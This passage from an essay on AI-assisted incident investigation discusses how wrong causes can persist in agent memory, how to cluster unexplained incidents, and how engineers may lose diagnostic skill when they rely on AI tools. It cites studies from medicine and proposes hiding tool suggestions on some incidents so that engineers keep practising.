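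Correcting the entry for a re-opened case that had the wrong cause may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an agent may have acted on a wrong lesson in later tasks, and can derive the same lesson again from the records of those tasks. Across nine combinations of test and model, agents that kept records of what they had done but discarded the lessons after each use succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only the lessons. The tasks were simulated household chores, shopping and science experiments, so the result may not carry over to outages. Still, it is a reason to keep the raw evidence beside every summary and to check later incidents that relied on a withdrawn cause.

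Finally, somebody should look for clusters among the entries marked "unknown" and those with the lowest grade, grouping them by symptoms and circumstances rather than by recorded cause, which may be wrong. Four unexplained crashes on machines with the same part may reveal a new failure that a single crash would not. Investigators looked again at the Comet's cabin partly because the second crash resembled the first. AI is well suited to this search because it can compare thousands of old reports, and it may find clusters that people miss. If the team discovers a new cause, it should relabel the old cases, or the record will understate how often that cause has occurred.

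### Losing the skill to investigate

All of these rules depend on people who can find a cause without the tool, and they may lose that ability if they rarely use it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes between losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning it wrong by trusting faulty advice. The review also notes that experienced doctors can be novices when they face an unfamiliar illness. An engineer might therefore stay good at diagnosing familiar failures but get less practice reasoning about unfamiliar ones.

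Palcuie thinks it's unclear what an engineer learns by approving a repair when Claude has found the fault and proposed the fix. Palcuie also worries that senior engineers have less reason to prevent failures that no longer wake them up, and that junior engineers miss the easy incidents that would have prepared them for a hard one. Palcuie presents these as concerns, not findings, and admits to having no answer.

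Sánchez searched four databases and found only one study that measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI. It was the Polish study, in which 19 experienced endoscopists found fewer adenomas unaided after they began using the tool. The drop was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its cause is uncertain without a control group. The study was too short to show whether the loss would last. Sánchez classes the drop as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from diagnosing a service failure, and no one has measured whether on-call engineers get worse at diagnosis.

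D'Antonio and Xie, however, say that new team members learned procedures faster by watching the agent work through live incidents. This is one team's impression, and following a procedure differs from finding an undocumented cause, but it suggests that the effect may depend on whether people see the agent's steps or only its answer.

A team could hide the tool's suggestion on a random one in ten minor incidents until the engineer has recorded a cause. Engineers would get regular practice, and the team could check whether their unaided performance is changing. These entries would also be independent of the tool, which limits the feedback loop. Hiding the suggestion would add some time, but only to incidents where a delay does little harm. For major outages, having one of two engineers work without reading the tool's message would serve the same purpose.
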